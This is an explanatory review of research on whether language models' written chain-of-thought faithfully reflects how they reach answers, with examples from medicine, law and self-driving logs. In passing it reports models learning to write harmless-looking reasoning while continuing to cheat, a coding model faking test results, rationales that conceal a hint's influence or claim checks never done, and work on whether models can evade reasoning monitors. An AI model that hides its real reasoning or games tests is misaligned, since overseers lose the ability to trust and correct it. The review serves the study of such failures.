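# Faithfulness of chain-of-thought reasoning in medicine, law and autonomous systems

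## Model-written reasoning and the decisions that rest on it

A large language model generates text a fragment at a time, predicting each fragment from all the text before it. A chain-of-thought is the intermediate reasoning the model writes before its answer. Researchers first adopted it because it made answers more accurate. It also reads like a person working through a problem, and people have come to use it as an account of why the model answered as it did. A doctor might read it alongside a suggested diagnosis, a judge alongside a draft assessment of a case, or an engineer alongside a self-driving car's log. Using it this way is safe only to the extent that the text is faithful, meaning roughly that it correctly states what caused the output.

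Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, illustrate the basic form of this reasoning with the school problem of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A model told to think step by step will typically write that it needs the third side, apply Pythagoras's theorem (25 + 144 = 169, so the side is 13 cm), add the three sides and answer 30 cm. A reader can check that the steps are correct, but cannot tell from them whether the model calculated the 13 or recalled 5-12-13 as a familiar triple from its training text, since either route could produce the same lines.

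Early chains-of-thought came from the prompt. The user adds an instruction, or a few worked examples for the model to copy, and the model answers in kind. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, tried this on 518 diagnostic questions from the US medical licensing exam, without the multiple-choice options. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date, got 31% right without a chain-of-thought and 46% with one. (The second prompt also contained two worked examples, which may account for some of the gain.)

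Reasoning models write out chain-of-thought reasoning without being asked. OpenAI released two early ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) identified the main novelties as training for chain-of-thought and reasoning that users could not see. Developers build these models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens the patterns of text that preceded high scores. OpenAI now says the reasoning can range from a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to tens of thousands. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, describes text in which the company's model, Claude, restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. On some current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, developers cannot turn the reasoning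 off.

When a user prompts a model to reason in a particular style, the model can write in that style whether or not it helps. A model trained to reason is more likely to use what it writes to reach its answer. Barez and colleagues concede to defenders of chain-of-thought that a model may be unable to solve a hard problem without the written steps, but they see no evidence that training for better answers gives models an incentive to explain themselves more faithfully. If the score depends only on the final diagnosis, training does not directly favour text that accurately reports how the model reached it.

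### Which text the reader sees

Someone who has "read the model's reasoning" may have read the raw reasoning, a summary of it, or an explanation that the model wrote afterwards.

Raw reasoning is ordinary text in the same stream as the reply. The blog post *What is reasoning* shows this with gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models that anyone can download. The model generates a marker that opens an analysis channel, then the reasoning, then another marker that opens the final answer. Software uses the markers to send the two parts to different places, but whoever runs the model can read all of it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* sets out a convention for passing the raw text to developers, while noting that the company's hosted models will not offer this for now.

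The companies behind the leading commercial models withhold the raw reasoning text. As of late November 2026, no setting in Anthropic's developer interface returns it. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but with the current Claude models they have to request it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of GPT-6.2 Astra and provides a summary only on request. Google describes the same arrangement in a guide that, as of September 2026, covered Gemini 3 and 2.5 but not the newer Gemini 4. However, Google Cloud's *Thinking* says users of its Agent Studio can view the "full thinking process", which could mean the raw text or an uncut summary. These policies apply to developers who build products on the models, and the companies' own chat apps may differ.

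OpenAI cites safety as a reason for not showing raw reasoning in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which dates from the older o3 and o4-mini models. Anthropic cites preventing misuse. Google once showed raw reasoning, and developers objected when it switched to summaries. According to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind*, the product manager Logan Kilpatrick called the change "purely cosmetic" and added that very few people read the thoughts in the Gemini app.

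The difference between a summary and the raw reasoning matters to someone who wants to know why a model reached a decision. A summary compresses up to tens of thousands of tokens into a few paragraphs, and it could omit the line in which the model set aside a lab result. Experiments on raw reasoning therefore don't settle how far a doctor can trust a summary, which could be less faithful than the text it summarizes. A summary can also differ from the reply. In OpenAI's example, which uses the question "What is the capital of France?", the summary describes keeping the reply brief while perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm, but the reply is one plain sentence naming Paris.

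Most people, though, read a model's reasons in its reply. In an example from Anthropic's guide, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary of its reasoning gives three short divisions and the result, 21. The reply then starts from the beginning, with a heading and a statement that Claude will use the Euclidean algorithm, as though the problem were still unsolved. The two accounts agree here, but the model wrote the second when it already had the answer. The same is true of any explanation a user gets by asking "why?" afterwards.

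In *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, the records of 200 fertility patients along with the diagnoses and treatment plans their doctors had already settled on. The model then wrote step-by-step reasoning from each patient's records to the diagnosis and plan. Senior clinicians rated this reasoning for logic, use of key information and clinical accuracy, and gave the highest ratings when the prompt contained carefully chosen examples. The model's reasoning cannot be the reason for those decisions, because doctors had made them years earlier, between 2020 and 2022. Liu and colleagues are open about this, and want to use the reasoning to train medical models that explain themselves. Those models would still be learning from reasons written after the conclusion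 was reached.

### A diagnosis, a legal draft and a driving log

What a misleading rationale can do depends on who reads it and how much they can still change.

In medicine, the reader is usually a doctor who has not yet acted and can still examine the patient again, order a test or decide on something else. Savage and colleagues included in their prompts the case of an 80-year-old woman who becomes breathless and drowsy shortly after hip surgery and has small red spots on her chest. They wrote an example rationale for GPT-4 to imitate. It lists possible causes, from a clot in the lung to a drug reaction, and gives fat embolism as the diagnosis because the spots make it more likely. In the workflow they propose, the doctor reads a rationale of this kind next to the suggested diagnosis and judges the suggestion by checking the rationale's facts and logic.

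A doctor who checks a model's rationale can catch some wrong answers. When Savage and colleagues reviewed 100 of GPT-4's rationales, they found false logical statements in 65% of those for wrong answers and 18% of those for right ones. That leaves about a third of the wrong answers with no such error to catch. The check also tests only whether the argument is sound, and a sound argument need not be the one that produced the diagnosis. The same experiment suggests this gap may be real. The researchers had GPT-4 reason in several styles, including a Bayesian one, for which their sample rationale raises the probability of fat embolism from 0.05% to 5%, then 10%, then 60%. A doctor reading those percentages could easily suppose that the model had calculated them. Yet accuracy stayed between 72% and 78% whatever the style, and one explanation the researchers offer is that GPT-4 put its evaluation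 into the requested format after the fact.

Legal drafts give the reader more time. Barez and colleagues describe methods that lead a model through a legal syllogism before it predicts a judgment, or that break legal text into logical expressions. In a dispute over a rental deposit, for example, the draft would state the rule on when a landlord may keep the money, apply it to the facts of the tenancy and conclude that the landlord must return it. A lawyer reads the draft before advising the client or filing anything, and a judge reads it before ruling. Either can look up the cited law, dispute the reading of the facts or write the opposite conclusion. Once the judge has ruled, the losing side is mostly left with an appeal. Barez and colleagues worry that plausible legal reasoning can mask a bias from the training data. If the model favoured tenants, or people with certain names, before it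 got to the rule, the syllogism might still be flawless, and checking the citations would not reveal the bias.

Nobody reads a self-driving car's written reasoning in time to alter the manoeuvre. Engineers read it in the log after an incident, when they can change only the next version of the software. Some driving systems now use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and text and outputs movements, often with written reasoning in between. Barez and colleagues list EMMA, LightEMMA and Reason2Drive among the driving projects that treat this reasoning as a way to interpret the system. They imagine a car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the written reasoning reads "no obstacles ahead". An engineer who believes the log will try to fix a failure to detect the cyclist, perhaps by adding training images or adjusting the sensors.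 The actual fault, misclassification, will remain in the fleet. A judge might adopt a good argument whatever produced it, but a plausible argument for driving on doesn't help an engineer who is reading the log only to find the cause.

### How often research papers rely on the text

Barez and colleagues tried to measure how widely researchers treat chain-of-thought as a way to interpret the model. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers on the preprint server arXiv that were at least eight pages long and used "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning" in the abstract. The papers date from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o then read up to 12,000 characters of excerpts from each paper and assigned the paper one of five levels. Papers that used no interpretability or transparency terms were assigned directly to the lowest level.

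| Level | What the paper does with chain-of-thought | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no claim about interpretability | 63.1% for levels 0 and 1 together |
| 1 | Mentions interpretability only as framing | |
| 2 | Presents the reasoning to people as an explanation, but builds nothing on it | 15.2% |
| 3 | Has a method that needs the reasoning to reflect the model's computation | 18.6% |
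| 4 | Relies on the reasoning for safety, oversight or a case for deployment | 3.1% |

GPT-4o was prompted to consider which of a paper's claims would become false if someone proved that chains-of-thought do not reflect the model's computation. At least one central claim would become false in the 21.7% of papers at levels 3 and 4, but none would in papers at lower levels.

That figure is probably too high. Barez and colleagues classified 100 randomly chosen papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two sets of labels were within one level of each other for 80 papers. But GPT-4o put 10 papers in level 3 or 4 that the human annotator did not, and the annotator gave nine of those level 0. Most of the disagreements involved papers that use chain-of-thought inside a method, for instance as a reward signal in training, without claiming that it explains anything. GPT-4o's instructions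 gave some basis for its labels, since they list rewarding individual reasoning steps as an example of level 3. Unless GPT-4o also missed papers that belong in level 3 or 4, the share that the annotator would accept could be little more than half of the reported 22% or so.

The researchers ran further automated and manual checks on papers from the three high-stakes fields. They placed 14 of 35 medical papers (40%) in the top two levels, 14 of 37 on autonomous systems (38%) and 3 of 13 on law and finance (23%). The samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals are about 26% to 56% for medicine and 24% to 54% for autonomous systems, so papers in both fields do seem to rely on chain-of-thought more than the average paper does. For law and finance the interval is 8% to 50%, and three papers are too few to support any conclusion about the field.

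The first version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), circulated in July 2025, put the overall figure at about 25%. The newer version came out in November 2026, but its sample still ends in June 2025, before any of the commercial models that now lead the field. The researchers saw no decline over the months they covered, and the trend since then is unknown. They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from 276 papers with interpretability as a central goal. Only 20 of these (7%) used chain-of-thought as the interpretability mechanism itself, another 81 (29%) used it as a component of their method, and 165 did not use it.

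Published papers are also an unreliable guide to which systems are in use. A research prototype that explains its reading of a CT scan may never reach a hospital, and a company may already show doctors model-written rationales without having published a paper about them.

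## What makes a written rationale faithful, and how that is tested

The standard definition of faithfulness is older than chain-of-thought prompting. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A developer can easily achieve plausibility alone by training a second model on explanations that people have written. The second model will give humanlike reasons for whatever the first one predicts, but those reasons need not reflect how the first model works. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge could read such an explanation next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and mistake it for the model's actual reasoning.

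Jacovi and Goldberg argue that reading an explanation closely can't show whether it is faithful. A reader who doesn't know how the model reached its prediction can only judge whether the explanation sounds right, and one who already knows wouldn't need it. The clinicians who rated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about fertility patients were therefore judging soundness and plausibility. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in the input when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlighted words and would do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

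They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the computation, so it loses information, and a long enough search will find inputs on which the two differ. A more useful question is whether a given model's explanations are faithful enough on a given task or kind of input.

### Four conditions, one of them doubtful

Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions. The right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm can illustrate all four.

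A step in a rationale is causally relevant only if replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. Causal dependence requires the answer to come from the stated reasoning. This requirement isn't met if the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model still works through Pythagoras's theorem, but then copies 32 from the prompt without mentioning it. Completeness requires the rationale to disclose every critical cause, though not every internal operation.

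Soundness, the last condition, requires the reasoning to be correct by the standards of its field. Barez and colleagues call it "not a strict requirement", since a model can reason badly, but shortly afterwards they describe all four conditions as "jointly necessary".

The first statement is better. If a model's rationale gives the third side as 16 cm, and the model then adds 5, 12 and 16 to get 33, the geometry is wrong but the account is accurate, because the bad step produced the answer. If the model makes the same mistake but later adds 13 without comment, the account is unfaithful, because the 13 came from something other than the written step. An engineer looking for a fault needs the first kind of rationale because it reports the bad reasoning. In Barez and colleagues' own summary of the definition, which omits soundness, a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important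 factors and correctly describes how they relate to one another.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging individual rationales, has the same overlap. It divides unfaithfulness into post-hoc reasoning and "spurious reasoning chains", which include text with gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. Such text is often unfaithful, but it can be faithful if the model used that flawed argument to reach its answer.

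### Input, rationale, output

The input affects the chain-of-thought rationale, and the rationale affects the output, because the model predicts its answer from all the text so far. That text includes the original question, so the input can also affect the output directly.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measure the two routes separately. Let $x$ be a question and $c$ the reasoning that the model writes for it. Let $x_h$ be the same question with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and $c_h$ the reasoning that the model writes after seeing the hint. Finally, let $p_h(x, c)$ be the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer when it has question $x$ and reasoning $c$ in front of it. Then, averaging over questions:

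direct effect = $p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)$

indirect effect = $p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$

The first line adds the hint and keeps the old reasoning. The second removes the hint and substitutes the reasoning the model wrote when the hint was present. As an invented example, suppose the model gives C a probability of 10% at the start, 25% with the hint and the old reasoning, and 40% with the new reasoning alone. The direct effect is 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 30, so the hint affects the answer more through the written reasoning than directly.

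On three small open models, Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint had an indirect effect on the answer, through the rationale, even when the rationale never mentioned the hint. When the hint was an answer key hidden in formatting code, the direct effect mostly dominated. They conclude that these rationales are not purely post-hoc rationalisation. That seems right, but it should not reassure readers much, because a rationale can carry the hint's influence into the answer by arguing for C without mentioning that it does so because of the professor's opinion.

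Testing faithfulness involves two questions: whether the model used the text to reach its answer, and whether the text accurately describes the model's internal computation. An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it, but can still be true ("I chose C because the professor did"). Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, noting that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning the model did use can be unfaithful. They still treat post-hoc reasoning as a warning sign, because there is no strong reason to expect it to be true.

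### A right answer with a false account

Five invented cases show how faithfulness differs from the properties people confuse it with. Monitorability depends on what the reader is looking for, so the last column names a target for each case.

| Case | Answer | Sound? | Plausible? | Faithful? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model diagnoses appendicitis because the referral note suggested it, and writes a textbook argument from the symptoms | Right | Yes | Yes | No | Not for copying the note |
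| A model mistakes pounds for kilograms, and its rationale shows the dose it calculated from that number | Wrong | No | To a hurried reader | Yes | Yes, for unit errors |
| A model picks Canberra as Australia's capital because it takes Canberra for the largest city, and writes exactly that | Right | No | No | Yes | Yes, for factual errors |
| A coding model writes that it will fake the test results and does so, but omits how it chose the numbers | Wrong | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, for cheating |
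| A model rejects a tenant's claim because of the tenant's name, and cites a repealed law | Wrong | No | To a layperson | No | Not for bias |

Measurements also suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to faithfulness. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) identified which earlier steps each step of a rationale logically needs, and measured how strongly the model's prediction of that step depends on everything written earlier. They counted dependence beyond the logically necessary steps as unfaithful. On mathematical and multi-step questions, this measure of unfaithfulness had only a weak or inconsistent relationship with whether the answer was right, but it rose consistently with the model's uncertainty.

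### Why the text and the computation differ

Barez and colleagues attribute part of the gap between a model's rationale and its computation to the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. A transformer processes information in many components at once, whereas a rationale is a single line of argument. Given 24 ÷ 3, a model might retrieve the fact, use the multiplication table for 8 and compute the division in parallel, then write out only one method. They cite Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying.

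If an experimenter blocks one of several parallel routes to an answer, another may produce the same answer, which researchers call the Hydra effect. This makes a rationale incomplete and its incompleteness harder to detect.

Training can make rationales less faithful. Baker and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Barez and colleagues, added a check on the written reasoning to the reward during reinforcement learning, and the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat. Training directly for faithfulness has had partial success. Tanneru and colleagues penalised inconsistent rationales, but on complex problems the models often went back to plausible but non-causal explanations. Much of the evidence about internal mechanisms comes from small models, so it is uncertain how far it applies to the largest ones.

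### Hint injection

The most common test adds something to the prompt to influence the answer, then checks whether the rationale reports that influence. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked a model each multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young assumed that the hint caused the switch and checked whether the rationale acknowledged the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose rationales acknowledged the hint.

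Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach. Some of their prompts included an answer suggested by a supposed expert. In others, they arranged the multiple-choice options so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

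Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, the newest from early 2026. Across 498 questions, hints changed 10,276 answers. The share of these changed answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model uses at a time explained almost none of the variation. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those attributed to a professor, and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

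The figures of 25% in 2025 and 70% in 2026 do not establish a trend, because DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies and scored 39% in Chen's but 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests three reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition can change the result substantially. Young's main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether each rationale depended on the hint. A second procedure searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of other models. On the same rationales, the overall rate was 69.7% by the first method and 82.6% by the second. For the professor hint, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%.

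The result also depends on which text the experimenter reads. Young searched for hint-related keywords and found them in roughly 87.5% of cases in the raw reasoning, but only 28.6% in the final reply. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Keyword matching is crude, but a gap this large means that someone who sees only the reply could miss an influence that is explicit in the reasoning.

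A low acknowledgment rate shows that the model often leaves out a factor that changed its answer. A high rate is less conclusive, because the model may still omit other factors and artificial hints may be easier to notice than ordinary ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

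Zaman and Srivastava object that the hint test counts incomplete rationales as unfaithful. Any rationale in ordinary language has to compress the model's computation, so one that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the reasoning correctly. In their main experiments, at least 80% of the rationales failed the test. When they replaced those rationales with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings (60% in one), so the text had affected those answers. They also sampled many rationales for each question and estimated the chance that at least one in $k$ would mention the hint. For Google's small Gemma 3 model and the professor hint, that chance rose to nearly 90% at $k = 16$. They interpret the rise as a sign that the model omitted the hint for brevity.

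The distinction is a good one, but repeated sampling does little to support it. A model that mentions the hint in one rationale out of eight has about an 88% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent tries, whatever the reason for the other omissions. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the curve stayed nearly flat for the less obvious hints, which they think random variation wouldn't produce, but it would if the mention rate were close to zero. Also, a doctor or judge normally reads only one rationale, and if it omits the factor that changed the answer, it misleads them about the decision even if every sentence in it is true.

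### Removing evidence and rewriting steps

Ablation instead starts from what the rationale presents as important and removes or changes it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the basic form, in which deleting the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest should change the prediction, while deleting the lowest-ranked parts should not. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of training models to be self-consistent, gives a version for chain-of-thought. If the reasoning presents certain factors as decisive, the experimenter writes a new prompt in which those factors differ and checks whether the model behaves as its stated reasoning implies. This tests whether the rationale accurately describes the model's behaviour, and it works equally well on explanations written after the answer.

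Most ablation experiments remove parts of the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues cut off the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model after each sentence and asked for the answer. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the benefit of the reasoning didn't come merely from extra time to compute. Having another model paraphrase the reasoning made almost no difference, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording.

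If a model's answer stays the same after some or all of its rationale is removed, that is not direct evidence that the rationale was unfaithful. A model asked for the square root of 144 will probably still answer 12 if the line "144 = 12 × 12" is deleted from its rationale. It may never have used the line, or it may have used it the first time and recalled the fact another way once the line was gone. The same problem arises when evidence is removed from the input. If either of two findings is enough for a diagnosis, removing one won't change the answer, even though the model may have used both. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same with and without reasoning mostly when the model's prior belief was strong, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more common when that belief was weak.

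An experimenter can also corrupt a step instead of deleting it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct chains-of-thought, changed one step (for example, by turning a 2 into a 7 or ruling out the correct option), cut off everything after it and made the model continue. The model can then follow the error to a wrong answer, correct it, or continue to the right answer without correcting it.

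If a model gives a wrong answer after an error is planted in its reasoning, that is fairly good evidence that it used the text. A right answer is ambiguous, because a model that caught the error clearly read the step, but a model that ignored it may not have. These two cases proved very hard to tell apart. Jia and Mu had another model sort the continuations that reached the right answer, and the share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they worded the instructions. Some planted steps are also ones no model would write on its own, and Barez and colleagues point out that such unnatural text may make a model behave unpredictably whether or not the original step mattered.

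### Paired contradictory questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, avoided the tampering that hints and edits involve by asking ordinary questions in pairs that cannot have the same answer. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, on the grounds that the river is in India and therefore in the Northern Hemisphere. Asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it also tended to answer no, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Each argument looks passable alone, but together they suggest that something else, perhaps a leaning towards "no" on questions of this type, produced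 the answers.

Arcuschin and colleagues wrote 4,834 such pairs and had each of 15 models answer every question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards yes or no on that group of questions, and it did worse on the question where that lean favoured the wrong answer. The rates of unfaithful pairs for five of the models, all now old, were 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget.

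The rival explanation is that rewording a question causes the model to recall different facts, such as two release dates for the same film, and that it then reasons faithfully from each. This could explain a good part of the result, since 52% of the unfaithful pairs in the median model involved inconsistent facts without any switch of argument. It cannot explain the 18% in which the model used the same facts but argued differently. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the bias in the models' internal states before the reasoning began. Ambiguous questions could also distort the result. Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell when the researchers filtered the questions more strictly.

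A flagged pair is informative because no single stable rule fits both answers. The absence of a flag proves little, since a model that always favours the more famous place would answer both versions consistently. The test would miss this bias even if the model's rationale gave elaborate geographical reasons.

### Tests on internal activations

An experimenter can test a written step without altering its words by changing the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave a model chains of two to six lookups among invented names and prompted it to write down each intermediate name. For every step, they made a second version of the problem in which that step led to a different name. They then copied the activations for the different name into the original run, at the point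 where the model was writing the original name. If the model uses that step, its final answer should change to the one the new name implies.

For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer switched in 76.9% of cases, against about 11% when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane inserted the same activations at a random place. When they edited the visible text on the same problems, it switched in 88.2%. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the steps matter, perhaps because the model rereads an inconsistent transcript and adjusts. But some of the gap may come from the method, since the answer switched only 83% of the time even when they changed the underlying fact in the prompt in the same way.

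In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that only an intervention can establish that a concept inside a model drives its answer. They looked for internal concepts that a model uses both when it reasons in words and when it answers directly, then suppressed the shared concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The overlap alone was not a reliable sign that the concepts drove the answer.

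These tests come closest to comparing the written rationale with the model's computation, but they need access to the model's internals, which customers of the leading commercial models don't have. Barez and colleagues add that the more detailed methods scale poorly to large models, and that changing one activation can have unintended effects elsewhere because the computation is spread across the model.

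### What the percentages are percentages of

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged about a quarter of the hints that changed its answers, yet in a test using pairs of questions, fewer than one in a thousand pairs showed unfaithful reasoning. These results are compatible because the hint test counts only answers that a hidden influence is known to have changed, whereas the pair test counts every pair, including the many that the model can answer without such an influence. No test yet, including these two, measures what share of a model's rationales are faithful.

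Several studies also examine only correct answers. Jia and Mu did, and so did Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, work out what this does to the result. Let $C$ be 1 if the model's original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $A$ be 1 if the answer changes as it should after an edit to the reasoning. The rate among correct answers exceeds the rate among all answers by

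$\Delta = \mathrm{Cov}(A, C) / P(C = 1)$

The gap between the rate for correct answers and the rate for all problems is the covariance between being correct and responding properly to edits, divided by the share of correct answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right and responds properly to edits on 60 of those and on 8 of the 20 it gets wrong. The rate is 75% for correct answers but 68% for all problems. Pan and Pan tested four models on arithmetic, where a program can compute the correct answer to each edited problem, and found a higher rate for correct answers in all four. The gap was 7.4 points for GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems. Medicine and law usually have no such program for edited cases, so a similar bias would be harder to measure there.

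### Do hard tasks force a model to use what it writes?

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argues that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it is not a complete account of how the model reached its answer. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it has to produce the next piece of text. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write some of them down and read them back. The text is then part of the computation, so a model that needed this many steps to plan something harmful would have to do some of the planning where a monitor can read it.

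Several experiments support the premise that models rely more on their written reasoning when a problem is harder for them. Lanham and colleagues found that the model relied more on its reasoning for longer sums than for easy ones, and most for the algebra problems that it did badly on without reasoning. In Jia and Mu's main experiment, with Google's Gemma 2 9B, a planted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, where the model was usually right, 22.3% on a broad knowledge test and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. When they planted numerical errors in multi-step arithmetic, 64.5% of cases led to a wrong answer. On a random sample of the hard tasks, human annotators put the rate at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels, but the order of the three sets stayed the same.

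Whether a task is hard depends on the model. On seven of the eight tasks that Lanham and colleagues tested, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. A 2026 model may not need to write out its steps to solve a problem that a 2023 model could solve only that way, and the text does not show whether the steps were needed.

Models don't always rely more on their written steps as problems get harder. On Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup problems, Qwen3-4B used between 75% and 79% of its written steps, regardless of the chain's length. The weaker Qwen3-1.7B used 68% of its steps with two lookups and 30% with six. Jia and Mu also found no simple trend with difficulty for a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, possibly because it learned to check its own work during training. Both studies used models far smaller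 than the ones companies now sell.

The more serious difficulty is that a hard problem may come with a shortcut, such as a suggested answer that the model can justify without taking the steps needed to calculate it. Lindsey and colleagues gave a Claude model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

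Arcuschin and colleagues found something similar without hints, on problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. One problem is to find the positive whole numbers $n$ for which $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its extended reasoning, correctly answered that only $n = 1$ works. For larger $n$, it tried a single example with $n = 2$, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every other case, though no such examination appears in the text. Reasoning models also took shortcuts of this kind, but less often than the ordinary models from the same three developers. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain-of-thought is more useful for finding reasons to reject an answer than for certifying that one is correct.

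## When an unfaithful rationale leads to a worse decision

An unfaithful rationale often does no harm. For it to lead someone into a worse decision than a faithful one would have, four things must all be true:

1. Someone uses the rationale to decide.
2. The rationale misstates or omits what caused the output.
3. Knowing the true cause would have changed the decision for the better.
4. Nothing else reveals the true cause, or the mistake it led to, in time.

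The earlier appendicitis example, in which a model copies the diagnosis from a referral note but argues for it from the symptoms, can meet all four. Suppose the note is wrong. The surgeon takes the model's rationale as a second opinion that agrees with the referring doctor's, and operates on a healthy appendix. If she had known that the model was only repeating the referring doctor's diagnosis, she would have ordered a scan.

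Changing any one of the four conditions removes this kind of harm. If the surgeon makes up her mind before she opens the model's output, for example, the rationale has misled nobody. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that written explanations made people follow an AI's predictions more often, whether or not they were right. The influence can also help. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), reading a model's analysis changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, though the worst model turned right answers into wrong ones at a rate of 6.6%.

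If the rationale is instead faithful and shows that the diagnosis comes from the note, a surgeon who skims the rationale may still operate. The patient is no better off, but the rationale contained the warning, so the remedy is more careful reading.

Learning the true cause may also make no difference. If the surgeon has already seen an inflamed appendix on a scan, she will operate whatever the model did. Learning the cause could even lead to a worse decision, because a surgeon without a scan who hears that the model only copied the note might dismiss a correct diagnosis. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) call this situation "right for the wrong reason". They add that even a reader who avoids the mistake still has to solve the problem from scratch, so the AI has saved no time.

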